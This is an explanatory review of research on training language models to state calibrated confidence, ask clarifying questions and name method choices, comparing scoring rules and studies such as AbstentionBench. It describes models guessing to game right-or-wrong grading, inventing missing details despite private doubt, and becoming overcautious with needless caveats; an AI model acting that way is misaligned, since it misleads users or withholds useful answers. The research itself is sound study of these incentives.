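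The analyst should set the rule for the verdict before seeing these results, or they could easily pick whichever weighting gives the recommendation they prefer. Turner suggests writing standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start. These tell it to state each choice and explain why an analyst might choose differently. Zhang and Coston recommend checking the code directly for the outcome it uses, the records it includes and the weights it applies. The cooperative's analyst could run the program on the two farms above to see whether it returns 5% or 2.6%.

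## Training models to express confidence and state conditions

Standing instructions help only the users who write them. A developer can instead train a model to disclose its choices by default, often with reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The model learns to give whatever kinds of answer score well, even if users need something else.

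### How right-or-wrong grading favors a single answer

The simplest scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that saying "I don't know" is never the best choice under this rule. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining or asking a clarifying question earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined used this rule. The tenth used a 10-point scale but could still rate "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

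These tests influence models even when developers don't train on them, because developers use the scores to decide which models to release. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of them wrong but still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

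Tests of factual knowledge also tend to leave out method-dependent questions, which are hard to grade. SimpleQA's questions are each meant to have a single, indisputable answer. That makes sense for measuring knowledge, but a model could get a perfect score without ever naming a method. By contrast, annotators found about 56% of the questions in one collection of Google searches ambiguous, according to *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024).

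Kalai and colleagues suggest penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, a wrong answer should cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then lose points on average by answering:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

In the 2026 paper, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 took SimpleQA with the scoring rules stated in the question. When the rules corresponded to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

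A penalty for wrong answers suits questions such as a stranger's birthday, where the model lacks the information. It doesn't suit "Which is the world's largest economy?", because a model that has the rankings by both market exchange rates and purchasing power shouldn't say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard with the same weakness, in which the model writes two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent. If one answer used market exchange rates and the other purchasing power, the model could withhold two correct answers.

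Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguous questions. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. A grader who sees only the question and the answer can't identify the mistake.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a confidence level with each answer. Their reward subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

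reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap between the model's stated confidence and correctness is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the stated confidence is q, the average reward simplifies to:

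p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its confidence accurately. The first term rises with the chance of being right, so a model can't gain by choosing a worse answer that it can be more certain about.

Some other scoring rules can favor a deliberately wrong answer over the model's best one. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the model's stated confidence approaches 100%. If this score replaced the Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average about −0.07 points even if it accurately reported 60% confidence. It could get zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence.

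The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the researchers mixed with irrelevant ones. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model lacked information it needed.

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by that confidence. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

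| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate run on 15,000 math problems, calibration error was 0.10 with the calibration reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one, and accuracy was almost the same.

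Prompting helped much less than training. Telling the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty first reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibration-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where an average gap of 21 points remained. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method, still builds on correctness minus the Brier score.

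### Why "60% sure" can be the wrong answer

This reward suits HotpotQA because the model's uncertainty there comes from missing facts. The same formula gives a worse result on method-dependent questions. The example below is a new calculation, not one of Damani and colleagues' findings.

Suppose the training questions each have two defensible answers, as the question about the largest economy does, but the answer key lists only one. The model has both answers and can't tell which one is in the key. Its best guess matches the key 60% of the time. The best confidence to state is then 60%, which earns on average:

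0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36

Claiming 100% confidence would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If grading requires an exact match, as it did on HotpotQA, a reply with both labelled answers counts as wrong and scores zero at best. The most useful reply therefore scores lower than even the overconfident one.

Training would push the model toward answering "The United States, 60% sure". This answer is well calibrated, but the 60% is the model's chance of matching the answer key and doesn't reflect any doubt about the size of either economy. The user needs a figure for each method.

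Some training prompts encourage this mistake. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to consider "ambiguities in answer or grading" when it sets its confidence. The model could name the ambiguity in its written analysis, but the prompt offers points only for a correct answer and accurate confidence.

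Asking a model for several answers doesn't fully solve the problem either. A prompt in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) asks for several answers and a confidence for each, but not the interpretation behind each one. A reader who saw "United States, 0.60; China, 0.40" would still think only one could be right.

### Reasoning training and incomplete questions

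In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason at length made them worse at noticing missing details, at least in the models they tested. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 data sets, that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given.

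The researchers' definition of "abstention" includes saying "I don't know", asking for the weight, adding a relevant caveat, or answering only part of the question. They compared two models before and after reasoning training and found that abstention was 24% lower on average afterward. It fell even on math and science questions, which such training covers.

The models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, and some invented the missing detail. Longer reasoning made one of the models, s1.1, more accurate on complete questions, but it stayed the same or got worse at abstaining when questions were incomplete.

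A second comparison helps identify the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after successive stages of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question when the model learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. It fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. The exception was questions with missing background details, where abstention fell sharply in the first stage. The researchers suggest that the examples used in that stage included too few such questions.

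These results are good evidence that a correctness reward can discourage useful caveats, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models behave. The AI judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Most of the newer models that Yadav and colleagues tested did mention the choice of investment plan. A better system prompt also made the older models abstain more often without adding many unnecessary abstentions, so some of the problem was easy to fix.

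### Whether raters prefer confident answers

Many researchers blame human feedback for AI assistants' overconfidence. Developers often have people compare answers, then train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer. If raters like confident text, the reward model will score it higher. The 2025 survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* states that this kind of training rewards confidence regardless of correctness, but it doesn't test that claim.

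Other explanations are also conjectures. Zhang and colleagues suspect that raters judge only the next reply, and so prefer a complete answer based on an assumption to a clarifying question. Su and Cardie argue that models detect ambiguity but don't mention it when doing so earns no reward. Neither paper measured what raters prefer.

Leng and colleagues, whose work Damani and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. They found that reward models tended to favor answers with high stated confidence regardless of quality. This doesn't establish that reward models favor answers that leave the method unstated. "The United States at market exchange rates" sounds just as confident as "the United States", so a bias toward confidence wouldn't obviously lower the score of the answer that names its method.

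The Tülu results also suggest that human preferences don't explain the whole problem, since abstention mostly improved during preference training. To find the cause, a developer could show raters the same answer with and without a method label, and separately with and without a vague caveat. The remedy would be quite different if raters disliked only the caveat than if they disliked both.

### Training on later turns

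A rater who sees only a clarifying question can't tell whether it will lead to a good answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated the rest of the conversation before judging the first reply. Each simulated user wanted a particular answer and responded to the question accordingly. The researchers then compared first replies by how many users got the answer they wanted.

Suppose five people ask which continent is the most diverse, and three mean genetic diversity while two mean religious diversity. Answering "Africa" satisfies only the first three. Asking which kind they mean could satisfy all five, so training would favor asking. If all five meant genetic diversity, either reply could satisfy everyone, and the researchers' rule breaks ties in favor of answering directly.

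Across three small models, this training improved the match between the models' answers and the users' intended ones by 4% to 5% compared with standard preference training. It also improved decisions about when to ask by 3%. These gains are modest, and the comparison left out replies that give both answers with labels, a promising option that could satisfy all five people without an extra turn.

A later paper, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), refines the simulated user by giving it a hidden condition that determines what the question means. The user answers the agent's questions only from that condition and dismisses irrelevant ones. In one version, the user also judges whether the final answer fits the intended meaning. This solves the answer-key problem, because "China" would be correct for a user who meant purchasing power and incorrect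 for one who meant market exchange rates.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a practical way to create such training data. The researchers start with a complete request, hide parts of it, and limit how many questions the model may ask. They then test the trained assistant with real people, measuring the quality of the result and the burden on the user. A developer could hide the method in the same way, by changing "What was the U-3 unemployment rate in October?" to "What was unemployment in October?"

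Asking the right number of questions is hard to learn. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) used conversations in which the assistant had to work out which object the user meant. An untrained model asked something in 51.9% of the conversations that needed no question, but asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the shopping cart. A reward based only on the number of questions would therefore encourage the wrong behavior.

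Training on worked examples did better than GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Damani and colleagues had adapted. The model trained on examples asked the right number of questions and then answered correctly in 86% of conversations that needed two questions and 48% of those that needed three, compared with 66% and 25% for the model trained with GRPO. So reinforcement learning is not always better, even for a task that takes several turns.

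### Rewards for several answers

Training can also reward a model for giving several answers at once. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the calibration reward to sets of answers:

reward = number of valid answers − average squared gap between confidence and correctness

If the answer key listed both "United States" and "China", a model that gave both with 100% confidence would earn 2 − 0 = 2 points. The confidences can add up to more than 100% because both answers can be correct.

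The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to list three possible diagnoses from a patient's details and symptoms. When rewarded for valid answers but not yet for calibration, it averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.62 for a model trained to give one answer and run three times. The three-answer model also used only 57% as much text. But its first diagnosis was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model.

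Adding the calibration reward helped the model judge how likely its diagnoses were to be correct. It worked less well on hard HotpotQA questions that had just one right answer. The model's confidences in the answers it listed tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. The model had apparently not learned to allow for all its answers being wrong.

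This method still doesn't show why there are several answers. Its fixed list of three would also annoy someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. Saparina and Lapata address both problems. Their model pairs each answer with an interpretation. For ambiguous questions, the reward is the share of valid answers the model gives. For clear questions, it is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so a single correct answer scores 1, and adding two incorrect ones lowers the score to a third.

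They trained Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, on two tasks. One used questions about a passage in a conversation, and the other used requests to a database. The table compares their method with a prompt alone and with training on example answers.

| Task and method | Gave every valid answer to an ambiguous question | Share of answers to clear questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, prompt only | 45.5% | 40.6% |
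| Conversation, example answers | 20.3% | 70.6% |
| Conversation, new reward | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| Database, prompt only | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Database, example answers | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Database, new reward | 74.1% | 74.7% |

On the database task, the new reward improved coverage without adding more unnecessary answers than training on examples did. On the conversation task, the model usually included the right answer to a clear question, but about three in five of its answers were wrong or unnecessary.

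Saparina and Lapata think the database task was easier to learn because a program could run each query and check the result exactly. The reward for the conversation task relied on overlapping words. They also showed the model three ambiguous questions for every clear one, which might encourage it to find ambiguity everywhere. But the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because they used it for both tasks.

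Although the reward didn't score the interpretations, human judges found that about 90% of them fit the accompanying answers. The model also did fairly well on a new set of database questions, giving all the valid answers 49.1% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the model trained on example answers.

For method-dependent questions, the training data need only a list of valid answers to each question. Developers can get some of these answers from human annotators who disagree. They would have to check the answers first, since one annotator may be wrong, and two may write the same figure differently.

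### Penalizing silence and needless caveats

Training that rewards any mention of ambiguity can overshoot and make caveats routine. For example, Saparina and Lapata's conversation model sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation and "Unknown" as the answer. "Unknown" was a valid answer in some training examples, and the model learned to use it too often.

Using a model to decide which questions need a caveat would teach the assistant that model's errors. Most of the models Su and Cardie tested labeled too many clear questions as ambiguous, so training on their labels would reward unnecessary caveats. GPT-4 recognized about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones, so its labels would reward answers that leave out a needed caveat.

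A harsh penalty for errors can also make a model too cautious. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. That threshold may suit a question about a drug dose, but it would be excessive for pub trivia. If training never states the penalty, the model can't learn to distinguish these situations and may be equally cautious in both.

A reward can discourage both silent defaults and needless caveats by counting what a reply leaves out and what it adds. The F1 score, which Zhang and colleagues use to evaluate sets of answers, does this:

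score = 2 × matches ÷ (items in the reply + items in the key)

A developer could adapt the reward by counting a figure as a match only if it is correct for the method that the question or reply names. A vague caveat such as "estimates vary" would count as an unmatched item. The scores below are new calculations, and none of these studies trained a model with this version of the reward.

| Reply | Key has one answer | Key has two answers |
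|---|---|---|
| One correct figure with its method | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The same figure and a vague caveat | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Two figures, each with its method | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two figures with methods and a vague caveat | 0.50 | 0.80 |

For the question about the largest economy, "the United States" alone would score zero because neither the question nor the reply specifies a method. Adding "at market exchange rates" would raise the score to 0.67, and adding China's rank by purchasing power would raise it to 1. A mislabelled figure would also score zero, even if the number appeared somewhere in the data.

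If the answer key listed all six American unemployment rates, the model would be rewarded for reciting them whenever someone asked about unemployment. The key for a plain question should contain only the official rate, while the key for a question about whether that rate hides a problem should also contain the broader one. People would have to decide which figures belong in each key, at least for a sample of questions, because a program can check a figure more easily than it can judge whether a reader needs it.

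The score also gives no credit for a clarifying question. A developer could simulate later turns and subtract a small penalty for each one, so that the model asks only when a question would improve the answer enough to justify the delay.

The training set should include versions of the same question with and without a specified method. Xu and colleagues' database requests already have this form, with two versions that specify a method and one that doesn't. A model would lose points for adding a caveat to the first two or for not mentioning the choice of method in the third.
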